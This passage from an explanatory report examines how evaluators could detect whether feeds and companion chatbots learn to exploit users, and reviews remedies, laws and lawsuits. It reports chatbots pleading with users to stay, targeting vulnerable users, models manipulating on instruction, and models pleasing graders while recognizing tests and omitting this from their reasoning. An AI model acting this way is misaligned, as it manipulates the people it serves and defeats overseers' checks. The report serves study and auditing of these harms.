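Here *b* is the predicted value of the best item available to the feed, and *s* is the predicted value of the item it shows. A gap between *b* and *s* is suspicious if it is large while the viewer seems settled and shrinks as her predicted chance of leaving rises. For example, the feed might have a clip it scores at 9, show her clips scored at 4 while her predicted chance of leaving is 2%, and show the better clip when that chance reaches 20%.

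Feeds hold back high-scoring items for other reasons too. A rule may require variety, or the company may be testing new videos to learn who likes them. Showing a bored user something better can also serve that user well. It suggests exploitation only if the feed had the better clip earlier and passed it over. To find out why a clip was delayed, the company can give the same candidates and variety rules to a ranker trained without any reward for longer sessions. If that ranker shows the clip at once, the reward probably caused the delay.

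Researchers can sample several drafts of a chatbot's reply at each turn, rate their warmth and check whether the system sends cooler ones to users who seem likely to stay. Sadness is the main confounder, since people about to leave may sound unhappy, and a kind system would reply more warmly to unhappy people anyway. Testers should therefore compare a sad user who wants to stay with a cheerful one who is leaving. If warmth increases with the risk that a user will leave, rather than with sadness, it would be hard to explain as kindness.

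Outsiders can study the order of the items a feed shows, though they can't see the ones it passed over. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) describes automated accounts programmed to act interested in gaming, food or both. The researchers recorded each video as 1 if it matched the account's interest and 0 if not, and fitted Markov models, in which the chance of a match depends on the current state of the sequence. If 30% of videos match and the order is random, the chance of a match after three misses is still 30%. A chance of 60% would mean that the feed's next video depends on the ones before it.

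That would still be weak evidence of withholding. A rule that varies the clips can produce the same sequence, and whether a clip matches someone's interests is a poor measure of whether they would love it. A test account also won't leave unless researchers program it to simulate boredom. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that such accounts often behave unrealistically, and that TikTok audits are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

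### Different treatment of vulnerable users

A system that mistreats a small group can look safe on average, as the experiment with 2% gameable users showed. Evaluators can measure this by comparing harmful replies to vulnerable people with harmful replies to others who make the same request.

As an illustration, suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and get harmful replies 60% of the time, while everyone else gets them 1% of the time. The overall rate is

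0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.2%

A random audit of 200 chats would find about four harmful replies. A system with a 1% rate for every user would average two, but it would produce four or more in about one audit in seven, so the auditor could conclude very little. If the auditor instead sampled 100 chats from each group, the expected counts would be 60 harmful replies in one group and 1 in the other.

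Finding enough vulnerable users takes a lot of data. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. At that rate, an auditor would have to screen about 30,000 conversations to find 100 with such signs.

Screening is also imperfect. In the illustration, suppose a classifier catches 90% of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Only 27% of the people it flags will be vulnerable, because the other group is much larger. A sample of 100 flagged chats would then contain about 17 harmful replies instead of 60. That is still far more than the one expected in 100 chats from unflagged users, so even a rather poor classifier makes the audit much more powerful.

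An auditor may look for the wrong weakness. Williams and colleagues showed that a chatbot could pick its targets by whether they preferred red or blue, so sorting users by loneliness or depression could miss the people it had learned to exploit. A company could instead group users by how much a suspect behavior increases their use of the system, then check how often each group encounters that behavior.

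Vulnerable people also tend to bring different problems to a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found more potential for harm in conversations with signs of vulnerability, but this may be partly because people in crisis are more likely to ask to be told what to do. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by giving copies of the same user different traits and comparing the replies each copy received. Outsiders can run a similar test by sending identical messages from accounts with different histories.

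Hooks should be counted per reply, not per conversation. If 10% of replies contain a hook, 41% of five-reply conversations will contain at least one, so people who chat longer will seem to be treated worse even if the system treats everyone alike. Some differences in treatment are appropriate, such as a gentler reply to a grieving person than to someone asking about train times.

### Did engagement training cause it?

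To find the cause, developers need two copies of the same starting model. They train one with the engagement reward and the other without it, then compare how often each shows the behavior:

effect of engagement training = *r*(with the reward) − *r*(without it)

Suppose a chatbot pleads with users to stay after 5% of goodbyes before training with an engagement reward and 25% afterward. If a control trained without that reward rises from 5% to 15%, the reward accounts for only 10 of the 20 points. The other 10, which a simple before-and-after comparison would also attribute to the reward, might come from fresh data or longer training.

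The control should get the same conversations, the same amount of training and the same rewards other than engagement. One way to do this is to shuffle the engagement labels, so that a reply's engagement score no longer depends on what the user did next. If the control still learns to plead, something other than the reward for keeping people talking is the cause.

The case is stronger if the behavior increases from one saved version of the model to the next, and if it increases with the weight on engagement. For example, the odd goodbyes from Meta's chatbot became more common with each increase in the weight on hearts. Developers need several training runs at each weight, because two runs with identical settings can turn out differently. The behavior also may not increase steadily with the weight. Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred moderate warmth to extreme warmth, so a chatbot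 trained harder for approval might stop getting warmer.

Growth during training can mislead in other ways. A later version may play every character better, including clingy ones. Its replies may also be longer, which leaves more room for a hook. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature it examined. Ratings were 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length, compared with 1.9 points for lists and headings. Evaluators should therefore compare replies of similar length.

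The comparison must also include the kinds of users on whom the system trained. Standard tests missed the harm that Williams and colleagues had produced, and they note that only those who trained a model can check its behavior on the training examples. A company's system could pass every public benchmark and still seriously harm users whom no benchmark represents.

Before relying on a test, evaluators should check that it can detect a system known to have the fault. Højmark and colleagues did this with their measure of whether a model follows its grader. They gave copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and measured the shift toward the grader's preferences. In an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after they trained the model to cheat on tests. A company that makes companion chatbots could likewise deliberately train one to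 be manipulative and check whether its audit detects the manipulation.

A capable model may recognize that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues show GPT-5.5 treating a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and siding with the user. Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't solve this problem, because the reasoning doesn't always show when the model is trying to please the grader. In their targeted tests, two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but mentioned it in only 30–32%.

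Outsiders can usually compare only finished releases. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations, and checked each reply against rules such as not using engagement hooks. xAI's models went from failing 67.3% of the checks to failing 13.8% in 19 months. These results can help people choose a product, but they don't show what caused the drop, because a company may change the data, the rewards and the hidden instructions between releases.

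These percentages also aren't rates of exploitation, because the checks cover nine rules, including ones against flattery and overly casual speech, and Huang and colleagues included a check only if one of three older models had failed it. They say that a violation marks behavior linked to risk, not demonstrated harm. An overall score can also hide a change for the worse. Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks than the Opus model from February 2026, but its rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16 points higher than its immediate predecessor's.

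Trends in real conversations are even harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying patterns became more common in rated Claude conversations during 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released new models. But the increase was gradual, and different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The researchers do not attribute the trend to any model.

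### Probing the reward model

A reward model can reveal what training would encourage before the chatbot learns it. Evaluators have the chatbot write *N* drafts, let the reward model choose the best and measure

lift = *P*(behavior in the chosen draft) − *P*(behavior in a random draft)

Suppose 10% of drafts contain a plea and the reward model picks one draft from each set of eight. If its scores are unrelated to pleading, 10% of the chosen drafts will contain a plea. If it always scores drafts with a plea higher, 57% will, and if it always scores them lower, almost none will.

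Sharma and colleagues ran a test of this kind for disempowerment, which covers conversations that could distort people's beliefs or values or lead them to act against those values. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to elicit disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones.

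This is mildly reassuring, since the reward model did not seem to actively encourage the behavior, but it also means that the model gave little protection against it. The grader sometimes classified near-identical replies differently, which could have hidden a modest effect. More importantly, the test did not cover reward models that predict whether a user will write again. Evaluators could test such a model with pairs of farewells that match in length and tone, only one of which contains a plea.

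Examining a reward model's internal representations may show why it scores a reply highly. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) measures how close the representation of a reply is to typical examples of several known preferences. Some replies were far from all of them, so the reasons for their scores remained unclear. A check for known preferences could therefore miss that a model gives high scores to pleading if nobody had thought to test for it.

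A positive lift shows that the system has an incentive, but the system may not have learned the behavior, because another reward may cancel that incentive. An overall lift of zero can hide an incentive if the reward model favors pleas to lonely users and penalizes pleas to everyone else, so evaluators need to calculate the lift separately for different kinds of users.

### Does the behavior work?

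Google DeepMind researchers distinguish how often a system tries to manipulate people (propensity) from whether it succeeds (efficacy). In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health topics with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same goal but didn't tell it to manipulate. A third group read cards that argued for one side. Afterward, the researchers measured whether people's beliefs had changed and whether they would sign a petition or give up some of their bonus.

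The researchers counted tactics only on public policy, where 30.3% of replies were manipulative when the model had been told to manipulate and 8.8% when it had not. The two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on beliefs or actions on that topic, but they sometimes did on others. On finance, for example, the version told to manipulate strengthened more people's existing beliefs.

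Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less persuasion, while attacks on outsiders and attempts to create doubt were correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The study also did not test companionship, where guilt might work better on someone who cares about the chatbot.

For engagement, propensity could be the share of goodbyes that get a suspect reply, and efficacy the extra time each one adds. If one app pleads with users to stay after 40% of goodbyes and each plea adds 10 seconds, it gains an average of 4 seconds per goodbye. If another hints at a secret after 10% of goodbyes and each hint adds 80 seconds, it gains an average of 8. An audit that counted only suspect replies would wrongly rank the first app as worse, even though the second gains twice as much time per goodbye.

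Efficacy still leaves the mechanism open. To test for attachment, researchers could assign some people to talk with a chatbot for weeks and others to meet it for the first time, then randomly give each person a plea or a plain goodbye. The relevant figure is

(extra time from a plea in the attached group) − (extra time from a plea in the new group)

If a chatbot's plea to stay adds ten minutes to conversations with attached users and two minutes to those with newcomers, attachment probably explains much of the effect. If it adds two minutes for both groups, politeness or curiosity is a better explanation. People who have used a chatbot for weeks also know it better, so researchers should confirm that they feel more attached to it and aren't just more familiar with it. The corresponding test for unpredictable reward compares steady and erratic rewards with the same average.

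### Signs in users

The most direct sign that people are not getting what they want is that their use rises while their endorsement of it stays flat or falls. Suppose someone's daily time on an app grows from 30 minutes to 45. Asked the next day, she says she regrets 6 of the 30 minutes and 18 of the 45. The time she endorses has risen only from 24 minutes to 27, so regretted time accounts for 12 of the 15 extra minutes.

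Questions asked the next day are a better test for exploitation than ratings given during use. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment. They did so much less often than average when there were signs that they had already acted on a message or judgment that wasn't really theirs, often because they regretted it. But the rate was above average when people had come to believe something false. Asking about regret can therefore reveal some harms, but not those that people haven't noticed.

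General questions about values may not help much. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that in later turns of conversations, how closely a reply matched a person's self-description had almost no relation to which reply they preferred. Asking "Were you glad you stayed last night?" is more likely to get a useful answer than asking whether someone values their time.

Regret can produce false positives, since someone may regret an evening with a wonderful novel because she had an exam in the morning. Researchers could ask users whether they also regret their other leisure from the same week, to see if the app stands out. Endorsement may also fall simply because the novelty has worn off, which is one reason the rising sadness and falling liking in the trial by Kirk and colleagues are hard to interpret.

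Carroll and colleagues proposed using past behavior to predict, before a company releases a new recommender, how it would shift people's preferences. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that researchers must also learn people's meta-preferences, meaning the preferences they want to have, because some shifts are welcome.

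Continued use after quality drops is weaker evidence. It may mean that the system retains people who no longer enjoy it, which the devaluation test tries to detect. But people also stay because their friends do, or because they expect the product to recover. Continued heavy use alone is even weaker evidence. Among users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed twice, initial intensity of use predicted intensity about a year later, with a standardized coefficient of 0.43, but enjoyment, habit and dependence could all produce that result.

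Separation distress is good evidence of attachment but poor evidence of exploitation. People miss good friends too, and users may be upset about losing a record of their thoughts or a tool they need for work. Even when the distress reflects a bond, showing exploitation requires evidence that the system used that bond to keep users engaged.

People can also come to rely on a system that nobody designed to attract them. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that among people assigned to a month of daily personal conversations with an AI that had no special emotional design, the preference for human support fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI support rose by 11.6%. A similar shift among users of a companion app would therefore not show that engagement training caused it.

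### Breaks and holdouts

Random assignment can separate a product's effects from differences between the people who use it and those who don't. In a randomized break, some users stop for a few weeks while others carry on. If those who stopped feel better and choose to use the product less afterward, much of their earlier use was probably unwelcome. But the first days may be unpleasant because a habit has been interrupted, and people may fill the time with a similar app. A break also measures the effect of the whole product, including parts unrelated to engagement training.

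A company can test the training itself with a holdout, in which a random group of users gets a version trained without the engagement reward and everything else stays the same. If the usual version increases both use and endorsed time, it is probably more valuable, but if it increases only use, the extra use is suspect. Together with the matched tests above, a holdout could establish all three parts of the claim.

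However, a holdout that recorded only ratings and time spent could miss the harm, as OpenAI's user trial of its GPT-4o update did.

Averages can also hide harm to a few users. If training lowers well-being by half a standard deviation in 2% of users and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations takes about 16/*d*² people per group, or 160,000 here. If researchers knew who the vulnerable users were and studied only them, they would need about 64 per group.

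### Which signals are strongest?

The table ranks the signals from strongest to weakest as evidence of learned exploitation. The order is a judgment and assumes each study is well run.

| Signal | What it can show | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout in which engagement training raises use but not endorsed time | The cause, and the lack of value to users | The company |
| Behavior that grows with training and with the weight on engagement, against a control | The cause | The company, or outsiders training an open model |
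| More harmful replies to vulnerable users in matched conversations | Targeting | Outsiders in part; the company for real users |
| Better items or warmer drafts held back until exit risk rises | A strategy of withholding | The company |
| A reward model that favors pleas over matched plain replies | An incentive to learn the behavior | The company |
| More hooks after goodbyes than in matched turns | The behavior | Outsiders |
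| Rising use with flat or falling endorsement | A problem for users, from any cause | Outsiders, if users share their records |
| Regret, distress or persistence alone | A possible problem | Outsiders |

Testing how a system responds when users say goodbye gives only weak evidence, but it can be the right place to start because anyone can do it in an afternoon. A large excess of attempts to keep users from leaving would be a good reason to demand the training comparison. No single measurement in the table is enough, since even the holdout needs a test of attachment or unpredictability to identify the mechanism.

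### Can outside researchers get the data?

The strongest tests need company data, and some of it has become harder to get. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that Twitter withdrew its free research access in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, in 2024. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check whether new protections work, such as the default time limits for teenagers in a settlement that Meta has agreed to but a court has yet to approve. Such limits could be a useful test of whether people welcome less use, but only if researchers can get data on the effects.

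People can donate their own records, though many don't. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers offered 1,590 survey participants $5 to share their TikTok histories. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those never followed through, so at most 227 people (14%) shared their data. People worried about their use may be especially likely to drop out. The records also listed only when each video started, so the researchers inferred viewing time from the gap before the next one. If a viewer put down her phone to answer the door, her time away would count as viewing.

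The European Union's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. The process opened in October 2025. By May 20, 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but none had obtained access, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting the day before between regulators and the companies to help get the first requests started.

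DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) gives one team's account of a rejected request for TikTok data. The team applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator replied almost four months later. The application failed on five of seven points. The regulator found, for example, that the team had not proved that its members were researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests. Such checks make sense for sensitive data, but they favor large institutions with legal staff. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) also describes legal, technical and organizational barriers.

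On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, explains that, starting four months after the designation, OpenAI must give vetted researchers access to internal data and undergo annual audits by auditors it selects. These duties apply only above a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a smaller companion app can avoid them no matter how intensely people use it.

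The designation may also leave out the conversations that matter most here. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. A conversation about a breakup may involve no search, and it is unclear whether regulators will treat it as covered.

Testing whether the engagement reward caused a system's behavior requires a control trained without that reward, which the company has to train itself or let someone else train. Even full access to logs can't replace this comparison. Logs can show that the system tries to hook users after they say goodbye and, with the right records, that it holds back good clips, but not what it would have done without the reward. Outsiders can run the experiment on an open model with volunteers, which would show whether such training can teach exploitation, though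 not whether a particular company's training has.

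## Can new training objectives, product limits or laws prevent it?

Whether a remedy works depends partly on where a chatbot's behavior came from. If a chatbot learned to plead with users because training rewarded it, the company can change the reward. Changing the reward wouldn't remove pleas that a designer scripted or that the model copied from fiction. A daily time limit would mean users see fewer pleas of any kind, but it wouldn't remove them.

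### Training on later judgments

The most direct change is to reward the chatbot for what users endorse afterward instead of what they do at the time. A company could ask users the next day whether they were glad they had kept chatting, and train the chatbot partly on their answers.

Adding such a question may not be enough. In the earlier example, a plain good night got another message 5% of the time and a plea got one 40% of the time. Suppose that the next day, 80% of people who got the plain reply are happy with how the evening ended, compared with 60% of those who got the plea. If engagement has weight *w* and next-day approval has weight 1 − *w*, the two replies score

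plain: 0.05*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*)

plea: 0.4*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*)

The plea scores higher whenever *w* is above about 36%. If a company gave the two signals equal weight, its chatbot would still learn to plead, even though the company could truthfully advertise that it trained on users' considered judgments.

Delayed answers are also harder to learn from. One answer may cover fifty messages, and most people won't answer at all. Companies can train a model to predict the missing answers from behavior, but if it learns that long sessions usually mean happy users, training on its predictions will again reward long sessions.

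Some evidence suggests that it helps to have people rate a chatbot's advice after they see its results. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues studied chatbots that advised shoppers. Training on immediate ratings taught the chatbots to give pleasing but misleading answers, because people rated the advice before finding out whether the product suited them. When the raters saw a simulated outcome first, the resulting chatbots did more to help people reach their goals, including in a test with human users. This approach may be harder to apply to companion chatbots, because their effects may take months to appear, whereas a shopper soon learns whether a product has the feature she wanted.

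Running an experiment for longer can also change a company's view of its own interests. Meta's analytics team has described a long Facebook experiment in which some users received far fewer notifications. Their use fell at first but later recovered and eventually rose, so a company that judged the change after a few weeks would have dropped it.

Other objectives have larger drawbacks. Ranking by stated preferences may reinforce echo chambers, and in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, penalizing shifts in users' tastes cut engagement by about 30%. No large platform appears to have reported using such a penalty. A platform whose engagement fell by 30% while its rivals' did not would lose a lot of advertising.

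### Do limits and reminders work?

Limits that people can easily dismiss seem to reduce use only slightly. Teenagers averaged about 108.5 minutes a day on TikTok before a default 60-minute limit and 107 minutes with it, according to internal figures that became public in 2024 through a lawsuit by Kentucky. Teenagers who reached the limit could enter a passcode to continue.

Limits that people choose for themselves do better. In an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limits. Those participants spent 22 minutes a day less on social media and similar apps, a drop of 16%, though nobody paid them to use the tool. The economists estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This is probably the best available estimate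 of unwanted use, but it depends on their model and doesn't show that the feeds had learned to exploit anyone.

Stopping altogether has clearer drawbacks. In an earlier experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day and raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, but people knew less about the news. They also used Facebook less after the payments ended, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit. The experiment left out everyone who wanted more than about $100 to stop, and these people, who valued Facebook most, might have fared worse without it.

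Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) came closer to testing unpredictability in a two-week experiment with 237 smartphone users in India. Those who received their notifications in three batches a day were in a better mood and felt less stressed than those who received them as usual. Those who received none saw few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing out. Batches are more predictable than ordinary notifications, but they also interrupt people less often, so either difference could explain the result.

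The case for hiding like counts is weaker. Instagram began testing this in 2019 and made it optional in 2021, after finding that it pleased some users and annoyed others. Since large changes in likes have produced only modest changes in posting, hiding the numbers probably won't affect most people's use much.

Little direct evidence supports chatbot break reminders. ChatGPT shows one after extended use, and laws in California and New York require some reminders every three hours. Participants in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, so a three-hour reminder would have reached almost none of them. Such a reminder could also miss someone who opens a companion app twenty times a day for ten minutes each time, depending on how the app counts a continuing conversation. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue that reminding isolated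 people that their companion isn't human could deepen their distress.

There is better evidence for making chatbots less warm. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, this reduced interest in AI companionship with little loss of helpfulness or, by the end of the month, of engagement. People who have chosen a companion for its warmth would lose much more, and the grief over Replika's update suggests that companies should not make such changes overnight.

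A much larger test of product limits is due to begin by early 2027. Meta has agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for users under 18 to settle lawsuits by nearly every US state. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Notifications will stop by default at night and during school hours, like counts will disappear, and teenagers will be able to choose a feed that isn't personalized. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour.

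Under a firm two-hour limit, a more gripping feed can't add to the time of a boy who would otherwise have stayed for three hours. Meta still has the same incentive as before to hold the attention of a boy who would have stayed for 40 minutes. The limit may therefore help the heaviest users most, without making anyone's first two hours more worthwhile.

Offering an unpersonalized feed is likely to reduce use among people who choose it. Researchers working with Meta gave randomly chosen adults a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 election, and those adults spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They also saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The drop in use could mean that the usual feed had been exploiting people, or that the chronological feed was worse.

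### California's lost ban on unpredictable rewards

California's legislature considered restricting intermittent reinforcement in SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. An early version, described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243*, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or encouraging more engagement, usage or responses. A later analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243*, used the psychological term "variable reinforcement schedule".

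Neither requirement became law. The marked-up bill text on CalMatters replaces both with a duty to notify people who might think they are talking to a human. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), which summarizes the bill as amended on September 4, 2025, emphasizes disclosure, self-harm and the treatment of minors.

It is unclear why the wording was removed. Two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill while it contained the ban, so industry pressure is a plausible explanation. But opposition to a whole bill doesn't show who objected to which clause, or whether legislators had their own doubts.

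There were good reasons for doubt. A reward in a game might be a coin or a new character, but in a chatbot it could be any kind remark, and chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness. A broad reading would have covered almost everything they write, while a narrow one might have covered only tokens and prizes. Also, no published study has found that training taught a chatbot to alternate between warmth and coolness.

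Losing the clause about encouraging engagement may have mattered more. It could have covered the pleas and hints companion apps use to delay goodbyes, but it would also have applied to a tutor that asked one more question because the student hadn't understood. A narrower clause could have barred operators from trying to delay users who have said they want to leave, except in an emergency.

The final law, dated October 13, 2025 in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, also requires operators to maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm and to report each year how often they refer people to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue. A companion app could meet all these requirements and still discourage an adult from leaving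 by saying it would be heartbroken.

### New York and the European Union

New York's companion law, which took effect on November 5, 2025, is narrower still and doesn't stop companies from training chatbots to keep people talking. It applies to systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue. Operators must have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

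The European Union's Digital Services Act makes much broader demands. Very large platforms must assess the risks of their design, including risks to mental health, and take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached these duties through addictive design. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's concern that "rewarding" people with new content through infinite scroll could put them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

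Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and others on harmful "rabbit holes" followed in November (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The November findings concern repeated recommendations of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. They address which videos people see more than when the rewarding ones appear.

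None of these findings is a final decision. If the Commission confirms the February findings, it can fine TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, up to 6% of its global turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. A fine would not necessarily improve the feed. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) argues for binding design rules instead of quick fixes.

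The EU's AI Act contains the closest thing to a general ban on manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

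The ban can apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The Commission's guidelines add that it can also apply to techniques a system learned without its provider intending it to, for example because manipulation earned good ratings in training. It could therefore cover an exploitative chatbot whose makers never meant to build one. The harm requirement is a bigger obstacle. A hint that adds 82 seconds to a conversation doesn't cause significant harm on its own. The act recognizes that harm can accumulate over time, but a regulator would still need evidence that hundreds of such conversations had seriously harmed someone.

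### What have courts found?

By December 2026, only one of the individual social media addiction cases in Los Angeles had produced a verdict. In March, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a 20-year-old woman $6 million. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

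That verdict concerned how two companies treated one person. It doesn't establish that their feeds exploit users in general, or that unpredictable rewards caused her problems. The next trial would have tested the claims of two teenagers, but TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap all settled with them by November 2. The plaintiffs had blamed autoplay and infinite scroll, among other features, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

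Courts chose these as test cases to help both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who notes that settling them defeats this purpose. A settlement isn't an admission of liability, and it can keep internal documents from the public. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks the companies have decent defenses because a plaintiff can rarely show that a particular feature caused her harm. But he thinks they don't want to make such a nuanced argument to a jury.

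Meta's agreement with the states ended a federal trial in its second week, so it too left the main allegations undecided. The states had accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use and of lying about the risks. Early announcements said the deal still needed court approval, but PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge signed it the same day, August 26, giving Meta six months to make the changes.

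The payment could reach about $17 billion over ten years, an average of $1.7 billion a year. That is under 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which The Malta Independent's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026) puts at $201 billion. According to the privacy group EPIC, Meta owes roughly 30% of the total only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching restrictions and make payments of their own. Its rivals' decisions are unusually important because teenagers who reach Instagram's limit can open TikTok.

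In New Mexico, a judge instead ordered Meta to pay $942 million and limit minors to 90 hours a month, the local news site Stocktonia reports. That is about three hours a day, compared with two under the agreement with the other states. A later $25 billion penalty in New Mexico concerned privacy and hate speech, not addiction.

Cases against chatbot companies are at an earlier stage. On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it longer (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*,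 2026).

OpenAI replied that it has built in protections for children and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This reply is relevant but doesn't answer the allegation about vulnerable users. If 1% of teenagers spent four hours a day on it and the rest spent 12 minutes, the average would still be about 14 minutes.

Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it endangered children. That month, the company and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families, including the family of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI's or Character.AI's chatbots learned to exploit their users.

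### What would a regulator have to prove?

These laws require very different evidence. In general, the easier a rule is to enforce, the less it has to do with exploitation.

| Rule | What the regulator or plaintiff needs to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Missing notices or no adequate crisis protocol | Small, since testers can check the notices themselves |
| SB 243 as enacted | The same kinds of failure and, for the rules on minors, that the operator knew the user's age | Proving that knowledge |
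| SB 243's deleted clause | Rewards that arrived unpredictably, and no reasonable steps to prevent them | Defining a reward |
| Digital Services Act | A poor risk assessment or inadequate protections | Showing which protections would be effective and proportionate |
| AI Act, Article 5 | A prohibited technique, an impaired decision and actual or likely significant harm | Linking the technique to the harm |
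| State consumer protection suits | Typically, unfair practices or misleading claims about safety | Getting internal documents |
| Negligence suits | Carelessness that harmed a particular person | Separating the product's effect from everything else in that person's life |

A legal case doesn't always depend on proving intent, because negligence doesn't require it and neither do the risk duties in the Digital Services Act. A company also can't claim ignorance once its own tests show that its chatbot has learned to make lonely people feel guilty for leaving. If it keeps the chatbot in service after that, it does so knowingly.

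But this gives companies a reason not to test, because comparing a chatbot with a version trained without an engagement reward may produce the best evidence against the company that made it. A company that never runs the comparison can say it didn't know. A duty to test would remove that advantage if someone outside the company could check the results. Meta's settlement partly does this by requiring an independent auditor who has broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

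None of these rules requires proof that training caused the behavior. The cause still matters when a court chooses a remedy, because an order to delete a script won't help if the next round of training produces the same plea.

### Speech, vagueness and adult choice

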